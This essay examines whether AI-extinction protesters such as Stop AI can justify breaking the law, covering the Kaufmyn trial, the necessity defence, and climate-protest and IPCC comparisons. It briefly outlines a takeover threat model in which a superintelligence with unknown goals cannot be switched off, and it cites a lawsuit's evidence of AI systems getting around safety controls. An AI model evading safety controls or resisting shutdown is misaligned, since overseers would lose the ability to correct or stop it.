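# Breaking the law over a contested estimate of AI catastrophe: what a protester must know and believe

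## What does it mean to break the law because of an AI catastrophe estimate?

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot Claude, sold shares to the public for the first time. More than 100 people demonstrated outside its headquarters that day, and at noon members of the group Stop AI sat down in front of the entrance. Police arrested four of them at the request of the building's owner, took them to a station and issued citations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, reported seeing at least four people in handcuffs by 2:30 p.m., including Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) also reported around four arrests.

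The people in the doorway believe that advanced AI will probably kill everyone unless someone stops its development. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is, so the protesters broke the law because of a forecast that many well-informed people reject. The subject here is what could justify that. Not every blockade of an AI company raises this question, because people can object to these companies without having any opinion about human extinction. On the same day in New York, police arrested at least four people who tried to block the Nasdaq building, but according to Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*, their main complaint was that the share sale would expose ordinary workers' pensions to an AI bubble.

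The San Francisco sit-in was an act of civil disobedience, which is deliberate, usually public and non-violent lawbreaking meant to change a law, policy or practice. People often break the law they object to. The Black students who sat at whites-only lunch counters in the American South in 1960 defied the rule they wanted to end. Stop AI does not object to the law against blocking doorways, so it cannot defend a blockade by calling that law unjust. Its defence has to rest on the blockade's purpose, and therefore on the forecast of AI catastrophe.

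### Stop AI and PauseAI

Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner founded Stop AI in 2024. Both had belonged to PauseAI, an older protest group. Holly Elmore, who leads its sister organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law. Reichstadter's current status in Stop AI is unclear. The group wrote in April 2026 that it had removed both founders the year before, yet in November he addressed the crowd through a megaphone and called himself a co-founder.

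In its written proposal, Stop AI demands that governments permanently ban AI smarter than people, destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4 (OpenAI's 2023 model), and disband the companies that exist to build such models. It plans to achieve this through protest and civil disobedience, including barricading company entrances. The November sit-in followed several at the offices of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. One of those earlier sit-ins, in February 2025, led to a criminal trial.

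PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, wants to halt AI development but leaves open the possibility of resuming it. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, its British branch calls for a global pause under an international AI safety agency, which could enforce the pause because so few firms make the necessary chips. PauseAI protesters sign a code of conduct that commits them to nonviolence. Stop AI also promises nonviolence, and both groups condemned the attempted firebombing of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home in April 2026. They differ over lawbreaking, which Stop AI practises and PauseAI rejects.

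### The argument and the number

The argument for extinction runs roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, a still hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Nobody knows how to check what goals such a system would have. Once AI systems can design their own successors, progress could become too fast for humans to oversee. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, speaks in AFP's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) of decades of AI research squeezed into a few months. If a superintelligence had goals that left no room for human survival, it could wipe people out, much as people have wiped out less intelligent species, and nobody would be able to switch it off.

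How much this argument should move someone depends on credence, which is how strongly a person believes something, expressed as a probability from 0 to 100%. Someone who thinks a coin is fair has a 50% credence that it will land heads. A person's *extinction estimate* is her credence that advanced AI will kill all or nearly all people. People in the field often call it p(doom).

Stop AI's published figure is greater than 99%. Its October 2024 press release gave the reason that no experiment or mathematical proof could show that such an AI would never want something fatal to humanity. But a lack of proof doesn't justify that number, just as being unable to prove that a bridge will stand for ever doesn't show that it will almost certainly fall. In an accompanying post, *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, one of the group's organisers conceded that this was a leap and tried to justify it by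 arguing that small failures pile up, machines need conditions that are lethal to people, and no control system can hold all of this in check indefinitely. These steps support a claim about the very long run. The same organiser thought it made no sense to expect human-level AI within a year, a prospect the press release had raised. Two people can therefore both say "99%" when one means this decade and the other means eventually, and that difference matters to anyone deciding whether to block a door this week.

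### What a lawbreaker has to claim

A high extinction estimate does not by itself put anyone in a doorway. A protester who breaks the law because of one relies on three claims:

1. Catastrophe from AI is likely.
2. This act makes it less likely.
3. She is entitled to act on her own judgement of both, although the law forbids the act and informed people disagree with her.

People don't always hold these claims together. PauseAI's members are alarmed enough to organise against AI companies but refuse to block the companies' doors. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap across the AI safety movement between how urgent people say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. A person can be certain of the danger and doubt that a blockade would reduce it, so the gap doesn't prove insincerity.

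Stop AI has offered two accounts of how a blockade helps. In its proposal, the group claims that a small number of people could "very easily" stop development by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. The events of 19 November count against this, since by mid-afternoon police had removed the four protesters and formed a wall of officers around the front door. The organiser who wrote the 2024 post gave a more modest account, hoping that a blockade would be a nuisance to OpenAI and draw public attention, while a much larger movement did the main work.

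The other account, in which the blockade works by persuading people, is more plausible but harder to check. Stop AI cites research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, according to which peaceful movements that engage 3.5% of a population have a very high success rate against tyrannical governments. In the United States 3.5% is about 12 million people. The finding also concerns overthrowing governments, not banning a technology worldwide, and Stop AI says it cites the figure only to show the power of peaceful protest. Reichstadter told KQED in *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* that the OpenAI blockades had won attention around the world. They did win some, but attention can also do harm. A commenter under the 2024 post warned that readers would look up what experts think, find that only a fringe minority accepts the 99% figure, and dismiss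 the group as cranks. David Krueger, an AI professor who shares the worry about AI and spoke at the November protest, questioned in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* how much the demonstrations would influence Anthropic's employees.

Stop AI admits that civil disobedience may fail but says "it is worth trying if we are all going to die". This is a sound reason to accept personal consequences such as a criminal record, which matters little compared with death. But it doesn't address the worry that a blockade might backfire, for instance by making sympathetic politicians keep their distance. If a blockade is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, the size of the catastrophe counts as much against acting as for it. Whether protesters put the chance of catastrophe at 99% or 5%, they can't tell from that estimate whether a blockade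 would raise or lower it.

The protesters give the least attention to the claim that they are entitled to act. The closest they come to an argument for it is an appeal to public opinion. In a 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 63% of Americans agreed that regulators should actively prevent superintelligence, and Stop AI concludes that the government is ignoring the people. The organiser concedes in the post that clicking an answer in a poll with a particular framing commits nobody to much. Even a sound poll would show only that a majority wants regulation, not that it wants a small group to shut an office. Elmore describes her own group's lobbying as "democratic change through democratic means", which implies an objection to the blockaders that would hold even if they were right about the danger.

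### Facts, evidence and belief

An everyday case helps show what "justified" could mean here. A woman walking past a house thinks it is on fire and breaks down the door. She too makes three claims: that there is a fire, that breaking the door will help, and that it is up to her to do it. She might be right about the fire but wrong about the door, because opening it lets in air that feeds the flames. Or she might be right about both but wrong that it is up to her, because a fire crew is already there telling her to keep back.

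Even if we consider only the fire, and not the door or the fire crew, breaking the door can be justified in one sense and not in another. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), separated several senses in which an act can be right or wrong, and three of them matter here. An act has a *fact-relative* justification if it is right given all the relevant facts, whether or not anyone knows them. It has an *evidence-relative* justification if it is right given what the person's evidence supports. It has a *belief-relative* justification if it would be right if the person's beliefs were true.

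| What she sees, and what is really happening | Fact-relative | Evidence-relative | Belief-relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick smoke from a window; a fire, with a child asleep upstairs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thick smoke from a window; the owner is testing a smoke machine for a play | No | Yes | Yes |
| Steam from a laundry vent, which she takes for smoke without a second look; no fire | No | No | Yes |
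| The same steam and the same hasty belief; by chance a fire has just started at the back, with a child asleep upstairs | Yes | No | Yes |

The last column never changes, because in every row she sincerely believes that the house is burning.

Fact-relative justification is of little use to a protester who has to decide now, because nobody yet knows whether superintelligence would kill everyone. Later events may not settle the matter either. If the world survives, critics will say that there was never any danger, and protesters may say that their warnings came in time. A protester can apply belief-relative justification immediately, but if she consults only her own beliefs, she has no check on whether they are well founded.

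Most of the argument is therefore about evidence. The protester is in a better position than the woman who mistook steam for smoke, because former employees of the leading companies share her fear, and Anthropic's share-sale documents, which Pho quotes, warned that advanced AI without proper guardrails could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a warning that something could happen falls far short of a 99% credence that it will. Her evidence is also harder to interpret than smoke, which anyone on the street can see and knows the usual meaning of. People who have studied AI for years reach opposite conclusions about the same systems, and she has to take their disagreement into account. And evidence of danger is not evidence that a blockade reduces it, just as a passer-by can't learn from seeing smoke what the air will do when the door gives way.

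### Justification and excuse

A person who justifies her act claims that it was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances, while a person who offers an excuse admits that it was wrong but denies that she deserves some or all of the blame. If someone breaks a door because she mistook steam for smoke, neither the facts nor the evidence justify her act. She may have an excuse because she meant well, though a weak one if a second look would have corrected her mistake. If there was smoke but no fire, philosophers disagree about whether her reasonable mistake justifies the act or merely excuses it.

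If breaking the door is justified, a neighbour may lend her a crowbar. If it is only excusable, a neighbour who knows about the laundry vent should stop her, but can forgive her afterwards. The excuse also applies only until somebody shows her the vent, so she cannot use it to break the door again the next day.

Stop AI needs a justification, not just an excuse, because it asks other people to join in and intends to continue. In a 2024 post, the organiser looked forward to winning in court with the necessity defence, the legal plea that an offence was committed to prevent a greater harm. Members might then block AI offices "to our heart's content", which an excuse would not entitle them to do.

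Reichstadter's sincerity is hard to doubt. He has gone on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices and accepted repeated arrest, and he told Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, that he would do whatever it takes, nonviolently, because his children's future is at stake. If he also believes that blockades help and that he has the right to mount them, his acts are justified relative to his beliefs. But violence would also be justified relative to the beliefs of someone equally sincere who thought it would help. Stop AI's proposal rules out violence because it "will not work", but another sincere person might not share that belief.

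The central question is whether sincerity is enough to justify breaking the law over an extinction estimate and, if not, what else is required. A protester might also have to meet a standard of evidence for the danger, or for the usefulness of the act. She might have some duty to informed people who think the estimate is wrong, or there might be a limit on what anyone may do based on a disputed forecast, however good her reasons seem to her.

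## What have courts required of a defendant's belief?

Courts have rarely treated sincere belief as enough. Judges who accept necessity as a defence usually ask whether a reasonable person would have shared the defendant's belief. They also consider other questions, such as whether she had a lawful alternative, where her belief may matter little. One member of Stop AI has taken a necessity plea to trial.

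### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley and one of the group's lead organisers, was among them. OpenAI called 911. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026), police told the protesters they were on private property but could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain.

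Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. She was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that, on the morning she was due in court, she said her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would argue necessity. In support of her case, Kaufmyn cited a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that the worst outcome of AI development would be "lights out for all of us". Her lawyer subpoenaed Altman to testify, but the court quashed the subpoena in December 2025. The defence called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about the dangers of AI.

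The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts in June 2026 (CBS News, *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*, 2026). The judge, Michael Begert, dismissed the count of interfering with a business, which Mishaan attributed to "first amendment issues" in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Begert's court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, starting on 14 August. She was to serve seven, because each day inside earned her two days of credit. The court also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and to pay fines and fees, which she could work off through 128 hours of community service. She appears to be the first person to go to jail for protesting against AI development, according to Democracy Now! (2026). She said the verdict surprised her, given Russell's testimony.

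It is less clear what the jury decided about necessity. NDTV quoted David Krueger, the AI professor who later spoke at the November protest, as saying that the jurors had rejected the defence. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* also reported that they rejected her argument. But neither account mentions whether Judge Begert instructed the jurors on necessity, and the prosecutors' statement doesn't refer to the plea at all. It was still undecided whether he would allow the defence on the day Kaufmyn went to court, when she guessed that the trial would last about ten days if he did and less if he didn't.

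Russell's appearance doesn't settle the question either. In 2016 a judge in Washington State heard expert testimony supporting the necessity defence of the Delta 5, climate activists on trial over a protest against oil trains, and then refused to let the jury consider necessity (The Stranger, *Delta 5 Trial Update*, 2016). If something similar happened in San Francisco, the jurors who convicted Kaufmyn were not free to acquit her on that ground, so their verdict is no evidence that they found her belief unreasonable. If Judge Begert did instruct them on necessity, they found at least one part of the defence unproven, but nobody has reported which.

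### California's test

California juries that do consider the defence use a standard instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). A defendant must prove that:

1. She acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one avoided.
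4. She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the threatened harm.
5. A reasonable person would also have believed that it was necessary under the circumstances.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

The defendant has to show that each of these is more likely than not, which is easier than proving it beyond reasonable doubt. But the judge can keep the defence from the jury unless there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find all six.

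A defendant must actually hold the belief, and the belief must be reasonable. The first requirement resembles belief-relative justification, and the second resembles evidence-relative justification. The woman who took steam for smoke without a second look would meet the first but not the second. Someone who joined a blockade for the publicity, while privately thinking it pointless, would fail the first, however good the case for the blockade was. Kaufmyn could probably have shown easily that she was sincere, since she had already served short spells in jail for protests about nuclear disarmament and other causes, and said she was willing to go again.

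However, she had to believe that the act was necessary, not just that the danger was real. The Stop AI organiser's modest account of a blockade, as a way to draw attention, makes it sound useful at best, and hard to describe as necessary.

An AI protester should have little difficulty meeting two of the conditions. She did not contribute to the emergency, because she did not build the technology, and the danger from a locked door is small compared with human extinction. This assumes that the threat is real and that the blockade doesn't make it worse. It is much harder to show that there was an emergency and no legal alternative. As worded, these requirements also depend on the facts rather than her beliefs. Even if a defendant sincerely believes she tried every legal alternative, a judge can still point to one she didn't try.

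A California appeals court applied these requirements strictly in April 2026, a few weeks before Kaufmyn's conviction. Wayne Hsiung, a co-founder of the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere, had organised a mass entry to an egg farm to remove hens he believed were suffering, and had supported a similar action at a duck farm. *People v. Hsiung* (2026), available from the Animal Legal & Historical Center, upheld the trial judge's refusal to instruct the jury on necessity. The activists had taken legal advice, hired a vet, trained volunteers and timed the actions to coincide with a conference. The judges understood an emergency as something unforeseen that calls for immediate action, and concluded that people who prepare so carefully are not responding to one. They also doubted that Hsiung had run out of legal options. He had reported the farms to the authorities many times, but there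 was no evidence that he had filed the sworn complaint that would have required a magistrate to issue a search warrant.

This reasoning is a serious problem for Stop AI, because blockades, like most civil disobedience, take planning. One can object that the court confused the length of the danger with the length of the planning. A person who spends a month preparing to rescue someone from a building that will collapse in two months is still preventing a disaster, and it would be odd if rushing gave her a better defence. Lawyers on Hsiung's side have similarly argued that cruelty can be an emergency even when it is ongoing. But the ruling comes from the appeal district that includes San Francisco, so it gives trial judges there a strong reason to refuse AI protesters the instruction.

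### An honest mistake about the law

Hsiung won on another point, about his belief that his trespass was lawful. For crimes of specific intent, the prosecution must prove a particular purpose beyond the act itself. Trespassing with intent to interfere with a business is one such crime, and both Hsiung and Kaufmyn were convicted of it. The appeals court decided that a defendant who honestly but wrongly believes that the necessity defence makes his trespass lawful may lack the required intent. Hsiung had carried a law professor's written opinion onto the egg farm. The judges overturned his convictions for that form of trespass and for conspiracy because the trial judge had not let the jury hear about his mistake. They upheld his conviction for refusing to leave private property, which does not require specific intent.

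So an honest belief might be enough for a narrow class of charges. Seth Schalit, a lawyer for California's attorney general, complained that the decision makes a defendant's "own moral code" a defense and that "a belief in necessity is now a defense" (Roemer 2026, *Can you trespass to save a chicken?*). By July 2026 both sides had asked the California Supreme Court to review the case.

The objection seems overstated to me, though, because the ruling protects a mistake about what the law permits. A protester who knows her blockade is illegal but thinks morality requires it has made no such mistake. Stop AI's members have some claim to have made one, because an organiser wrote in 2024 that he expected to win in court with the necessity defence. Each conviction weakens that claim. The defendant must also hold the belief in good faith, and Simpson (2026) warns in *California Court of Appeal Rejects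 “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* that a legal opinion from a lawyer who shares the activists' cause may count against them.

The Hsiung judges ended their discussion of necessity by quoting *In re Weller*, a 1985 case about people who trespassed at a nuclear missile plant. The Weller court accepted that history may come to see some illegal protests as necessary, but said that people who defy the law "must be prepared to bear the short-term consequences of their actions". Kaufmyn had said much the same about herself before her trial.

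### What "reasonable" means when experts are split

California's necessity instruction does not explain what a reasonable person would believe when experts disagree. There are at least three ways to read it:

- **The majority reading.** A belief is reasonable only if most experts share it. This would make the test easy to apply, but it would also mean that nobody could ever reasonably act on an early warning, and it gives no answer when there is no clear majority.
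- **The range reading.** A belief is reasonable if it falls within the range of views that well-informed people hold. Russell's testimony would help a defendant here, because it would show that a leading researcher takes the danger seriously.
- **The conduct reading.** A belief is reasonable if the defendant formed it in a responsible way, for instance by looking at the arguments against it. Two people with the same extinction estimate could then get different answers.

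The closest guidance comes from self-defence, where the Judicial Council of California tells jurors to consider what a reasonable person "in a similar situation with similar knowledge" would have believed. The danger need not have existed. This seems closest to the conduct reading, and it wouldn't make a belief unreasonable merely because some experts reject it. But jurors could count the experts' disagreement as part of what the defendant knew. The guidance also may not carry over to necessity, because in *P. v. Pettway* the California Court of Appeal cautioned that the standards for self-defence do not necessarily apply there.

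I doubt that a protester has to convince the jury that extinction is more likely than not. She has to prove each part of her defence to that standard, and one part is that a reasonable person would have believed the act necessary to prevent a *threatened* harm. A one-in-ten chance of a building collapsing is a threat a reasonable person would act on. So a defendant could concede that the experts are split and offer a much lower estimate than Stop AI's 99% without weakening this part of her defence much.

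Her difficulty is that the expert dispute concerns only the danger. Russell is qualified to tell a jury that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but his expertise in AI doesn't cover whether a protester's padlock in San Francisco makes catastrophe less likely. To show that it does, a defendant would need evidence about how protest changes policy.

### Climate protesters in American courts

Disagreement among experts does not seem to be the main obstacle to a necessity defence. In climate protest cases, the basic science of global warming was hardly in dispute, though some protesters made claims that went beyond it, and the outcomes still depended almost entirely on other matters.

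The rule that has done most to close off the defence in federal court comes from an anti-war protest. In *United States v. Schoon*, decided in 1991, about thirty people had entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, and splashed fake blood around to protest against American involvement in El Salvador. The trial judge refused to allow a necessity defence. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that these protesters had failed to show imminent harm, a likely effect or a lack of alternatives. It then went further and ruled out the defence for all *indirect* civil disobedience, in which people break a law that is not itself the object of their protest. The judges gave three reasons:

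- A policy that Congress has lawfully adopted can't count as the harm to be prevented.
- An indirect protest is unlikely to stop the harm, because it works only if it moves somebody else to act.
- People can always petition Congress, so they always have a legal alternative.

Blocking the door of an AI company is indirect in this sense. The reason about lawful policy applies only weakly, since no law requires OpenAI to build superintelligence, but the points about effect and alternatives apply fully. Even where *Schoon* does not rule out the defence, sincerity alone would not get a defendant to a jury in the Ninth Circuit. According to the commentary in that court's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, she must offer evidence on every element before a jury can consider the defence, and judges assess it objectively.

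State courts don't have to follow *Schoon*, and climate protesters have done better in some of them. Only one of the three cases often described as victories for the necessity defence reveals much about what a defendant must believe.

**The Minnesota valve turners (2018).** In October 2016 activists cut their way into an enclosure in northern Minnesota and closed valves on pipelines carrying oil from Canada's tar sands. The trial judge agreed to let them argue necessity, and the state's appeals court let that decision stand. But before they could present that defence, the judge acquitted them because the prosecution had not proved that they damaged the pipeline. The jury therefore never weighed the activists' beliefs or any other part of the necessity defence.

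Thirteen people were arrested for obstructing the construction of the West Roxbury gas pipeline in Boston. Prosecutors reduced the criminal charges to civil infractions, roughly the level of a traffic ticket, so there was no jury trial. In 2018, after the defendants briefly explained themselves, the judge found them not responsible by reason of necessity. She ruled from the bench and did not work through the elements of the defence in a written opinion, so it's impossible to say which of them persuaded her. The ruling binds no other court.

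**State v. Ward (2019).** Ken Ward closed a valve on a pipeline in Washington State on the same day as the Minnesota action. His first trial ended with a hung jury, and a second jury convicted him of burglary. The judge had barred him from arguing necessity. An appeals court overturned the conviction but did not acquit him, ruling that he had offered enough evidence to put the defence to a jury. The decisive elements were reasonable belief in the act's effect and the lack of a legal alternative. Ward offered evidence that some forty years of environmental campaigning had mostly failed and that civil disobedience had worked in the past. Washington's test also helped him because it lets a defendant argue that he acted to reduce a harm, not only to avoid it altogether.

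Expert agreement has therefore not been enough for a defendant. Climate scientists could tell a court how bad the harm would be, but they could not show that it was imminent in the legal sense, that the defendant had no lawful option left, or that closing a valve for a few hours would help. An AI protester faces the same questions and has weaker evidence of the harm.

She would also struggle to match Ward's history, since neither PauseAI nor Stop AI can point to decades of failed lawful campaigning. She might fairly reply that she doesn't have decades if superintelligence is a few years away, but that commits her to a short timeline. A forecast that AI will *eventually* kill everyone isn't enough, because courts don't treat a disaster at some unknown future date as an emergency.

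### Honest belief in England

English law on property damage seems at first much more lenient toward sincere protesters. Under the Criminal Damage Act 1971, a person has a lawful excuse if she honestly believed that the owner would have consented had the owner known of the damage "and its circumstances", even if that belief was unreasonable.

Climate protesters relied on this, arguing that the owners would have agreed to some broken glass or paint if they had understood how serious the climate emergency was. A jury that found the argument far-fetched still had to acquit if it thought the defendant might honestly have believed it. After one such acquittal, the government's chief law officer asked the Court of Appeal to clarify the law in *Attorney General's Reference (No 1 of 2023)*. A reference of this kind does not affect the acquittal.

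In March 2024 the court accepted that the belief need only be honest, but it read the word "circumstances" narrowly. The circumstances of the damage include when, where and how it happened, and that it was part of a protest about a particular cause, but not the protester's reasons for supporting the cause or how urgent or important the cause is. The jury must therefore ask whether the defendant honestly believed that the owner would have consented on learning that this was a climate protest. What the owner would have thought after hearing all the facts about climate change is irrelevant, so evidence of those facts is inadmissible.

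The court reached this result by changing what the honest belief has to be about. It kept the test of honesty the same and did not have to call anyone's climate beliefs unreasonable. Very few people could honestly think that a company would agree to paint on its walls simply because the paint was a protest.

In a trial over damage to display screens at Heathrow airport, the judge excluded necessity because the threat from climate change was not proximate enough, according to The Canary, a left-wing British news site. He allowed the defendants to argue belief in consent, but limited the evidence of circumstances to the fact that it was a climate protest. In another trial, over a Just Stop Oil plan to disrupt an airport, the judge withdrew necessity, and The Canary reported that the jury therefore heard no scientific experts.

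At that second trial, the judge did assess the defendants' honesty, but on a different matter: their claim to believe that their action would cause only minimal delay and cost. He called that claim "plainly dishonest" in his sentencing remarks, *R v Daniel Knorr and others* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025). A court can check defendants' beliefs about the effects of their own protest more easily than their beliefs about the climate, because it can read their plans.

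English juries have sometimes acquitted protesters regardless. In 2019 a London jury cleared Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, and fellow activist David Durant. Common Dreams' *'Huge Moment for Justice'* (2019) presented the case as a win for the necessity defence. But juries don't give reasons, and their verdicts set no precedent.

The 2024 ruling would also apply to a protester who threw paint at an AI company's London office. She might have an unusually good argument about consent, since some heads of AI companies have said that AI could be catastrophic. She could tell the jury that the paint was a protest against AI, but she could not tell them how dangerous she thinks AI is.

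### Extinction claims in civil cases

A judge has also kept extinction out of a civil case. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued Altman and the company, claiming that they had betrayed its charitable purpose. In April 2026 the judge in *Musk v. Altman* barred Russell, Musk's expert witness, from testifying about extinction scenarios. The jurors could decide whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises without forming a view on whether AI will kill everyone. In a necessity case extinction is relevant, because the threatened harm is part of the defence, but only if the judge allows the defence. That again depends on whether there was an emergency and whether the protester had alternatives.

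On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking for a freeze on the development of the most advanced AI because of the risk of cyberattacks and catastrophe, according to Nagle (2026), in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*. They filed a week before the sit-in at Anthropic, in San Francisco Superior Court, where Kaufmyn had stood trial. The suit puts the danger itself before a court, and because the plaintiffs aren't trying to excuse a crime, they don't have to show that chaining a door was necessary. Unlike a blockade, a successful suit could also lead to a court order for the companies to stop.

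The four nonprofits' lawsuit against AI companies has doubtful prospects. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thinks the complaint has credible evidence of AI systems getting around safety controls but calls its claims about existential threats speculative. In September, before the nonprofits sued, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers were sceptical about suing to prevent an AI catastrophe.

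The suit matters to protesters even if it fails. While it is pending, a prosecutor can point to it as the legal alternative that a blockader ignored. If the court dismisses it, the blockader can argue, as Ward did, that the legal alternatives are futile. A ruling that the nonprofits are the wrong people to bring the suit would help her show that the courts were closed to people like her. A ruling that the danger is too speculative would also help her show that she had no legal alternative, but it would weaken her claim that there was an emergency.

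## What did climate protesters take from the IPCC, and where did they go beyond it?

Climate protesters could cite an official account of the danger. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, assesses the research on global warming every few years, and governments endorse its reports. A protester who kept to its findings could defend a blockade without first having to win an argument about climate science. But some of the best-known protesters claimed much more than the IPCC had found, and used those larger claims to explain why people should break the law.

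### How the IPCC reaches a finding

IPCC authors work in chapter teams and assess published research instead of carrying out new studies. Any expert who registers may comment on their first draft. The authors then revise the chapters and draft a short Summary for Policymakers, and experts and governments comment on this second draft. The authors must answer every comment on the two drafts in writing, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers with the final report. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments on drafts of the Sixth Assessment Report, published between 2021 and 2023. Review Editors check that the authors take substantive objections seriously and reflect real differences of view in the literature.

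Governments then meet the scientists and approve the summary line by line. They accept the underlying chapters as a whole, without discussing each line, according to the IPCC's factsheet on approval (2024). *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the process, quotes Chris Field and Vicente Barros, two former members of the IPCC's Bureau, who wrote that these sessions create "broadly shared ownership" of climate science. This is useful to a protester because she can quote to a minister words that the minister's own government agreed to.

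The authors express uncertainty in fixed terms. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, tied each term to a range of probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
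| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors also rate their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, according to how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. They should give a probability for an event only if their confidence is high or very high. If they don't know, they should not write "about as likely as not". Mastrandrea and colleagues also warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggested that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts.

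### What the consensus covers

In October 2018 the IPCC published *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC* (Allen, Babiker and colleagues, 2018), a special report on the more ambitious of the two warming limits in the Paris climate agreement. Its summary estimated that human activity had already warmed the world by about 1°C, which matched the observed warming to within 20%. By 2021 the IPCC had stopped hedging this point and called human influence on the climate unequivocal.

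The IPCC also projected that coral reefs would decline by another 70–90% at 1.5°C of warming and by more than 99% at 2°C. Limiting warming to 1.5°C instead of 2°C could reduce the number of people both exposed to climate risks and susceptible to poverty by up to several hundred million by 2050. The IPCC also expected smaller losses in crop yields, fewer deaths from heat and less flooding at 1.5°C than at 2°C.

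These are grave harms, but they don't amount to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and the summary gives no probability for either. Its findings on extinction concern other species. The lack of a probability doesn't mean collapse is impossible. Under the guidance, authors should describe the evidence and level of agreement for a poorly understood process without assigning a confidence rating. So a protester who expects collapse doesn't contradict the IPCC, but she can't cite it as her authority.

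### "Twelve years"

Extinction Rebellion, a British group that uses mass civil disobedience, declared its rebellion in London on 31 October 2018, about three weeks after the special report came out. The group's *How XR started* calls the report the catalyst for its formation. That probably overstates the report's role, since supporters had already given almost a hundred talks and workshops by the launch. But the report did supply the slogan. Extinction Rebellion's *Over 1000 people block Parliament Sq to launch mass civil disobedience campaign* says the IPCC had made clear that "we have twelve impossibly short years" to transform the global economy or face "truly terrifying, worst-case consequences".

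Two passages in the summary mention 2030, which was twelve years away. The first gives 2030 to 2052 as the period in which warming was *likely* to reach 1.5°C if it continued at the current rate. In the second, which covers model pathways that keep warming to about 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Neither passage describes 2030 as a deadline after which catastrophe becomes unavoidable.

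Myles Allen, the Oxford physicist who explained the warming estimates to government delegates as a lead author of the report, objected to the slogan in Allen (2019), in *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric*. He supported the school climate strikes but thought that "12 years" misled people, whichever way they took it:

- **Disaster arrives in 12 years.** Allen's best estimate for reaching 1.5°C was around 2040. Even if it came in 2030, he wrote, another quarter of a degree would not feel like Armageddon to most of the striking teenagers, who might then wonder what else they had been told. The IPCC had drawn no boundary at 1.5°C with disaster on the other side.
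- **There are 12 years left to act.** The pathways required cuts to start immediately, and even then success was not guaranteed. Nor would the battle be lost if the world missed the 2030 target, because every half a degree of warming matters.

Allen's date for 1.5°C now looks late. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* (Forster et al., 2025) puts human-caused warming at about 1.36°C and rising by 0.27°C per decade, which would bring 1.5°C by around 2030. The protesters' date may therefore prove about right for the temperature, but it would still be wrong as a date for the end of the world, which was Allen's main complaint.

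Extinction Rebellion's policy demand also went beyond the report. The group wanted Britain to reach net zero by 2025, a quarter of a century before the world as a whole does in the IPCC's pathways. Rich countries may have a duty to cut emissions faster than average, but that is an argument about fairness, which temperature projections can't settle. Allen (2019) wrote in *The Green New Deal* that many climate scientists were uneasy with the implication that "the science dictates" one specific policy.

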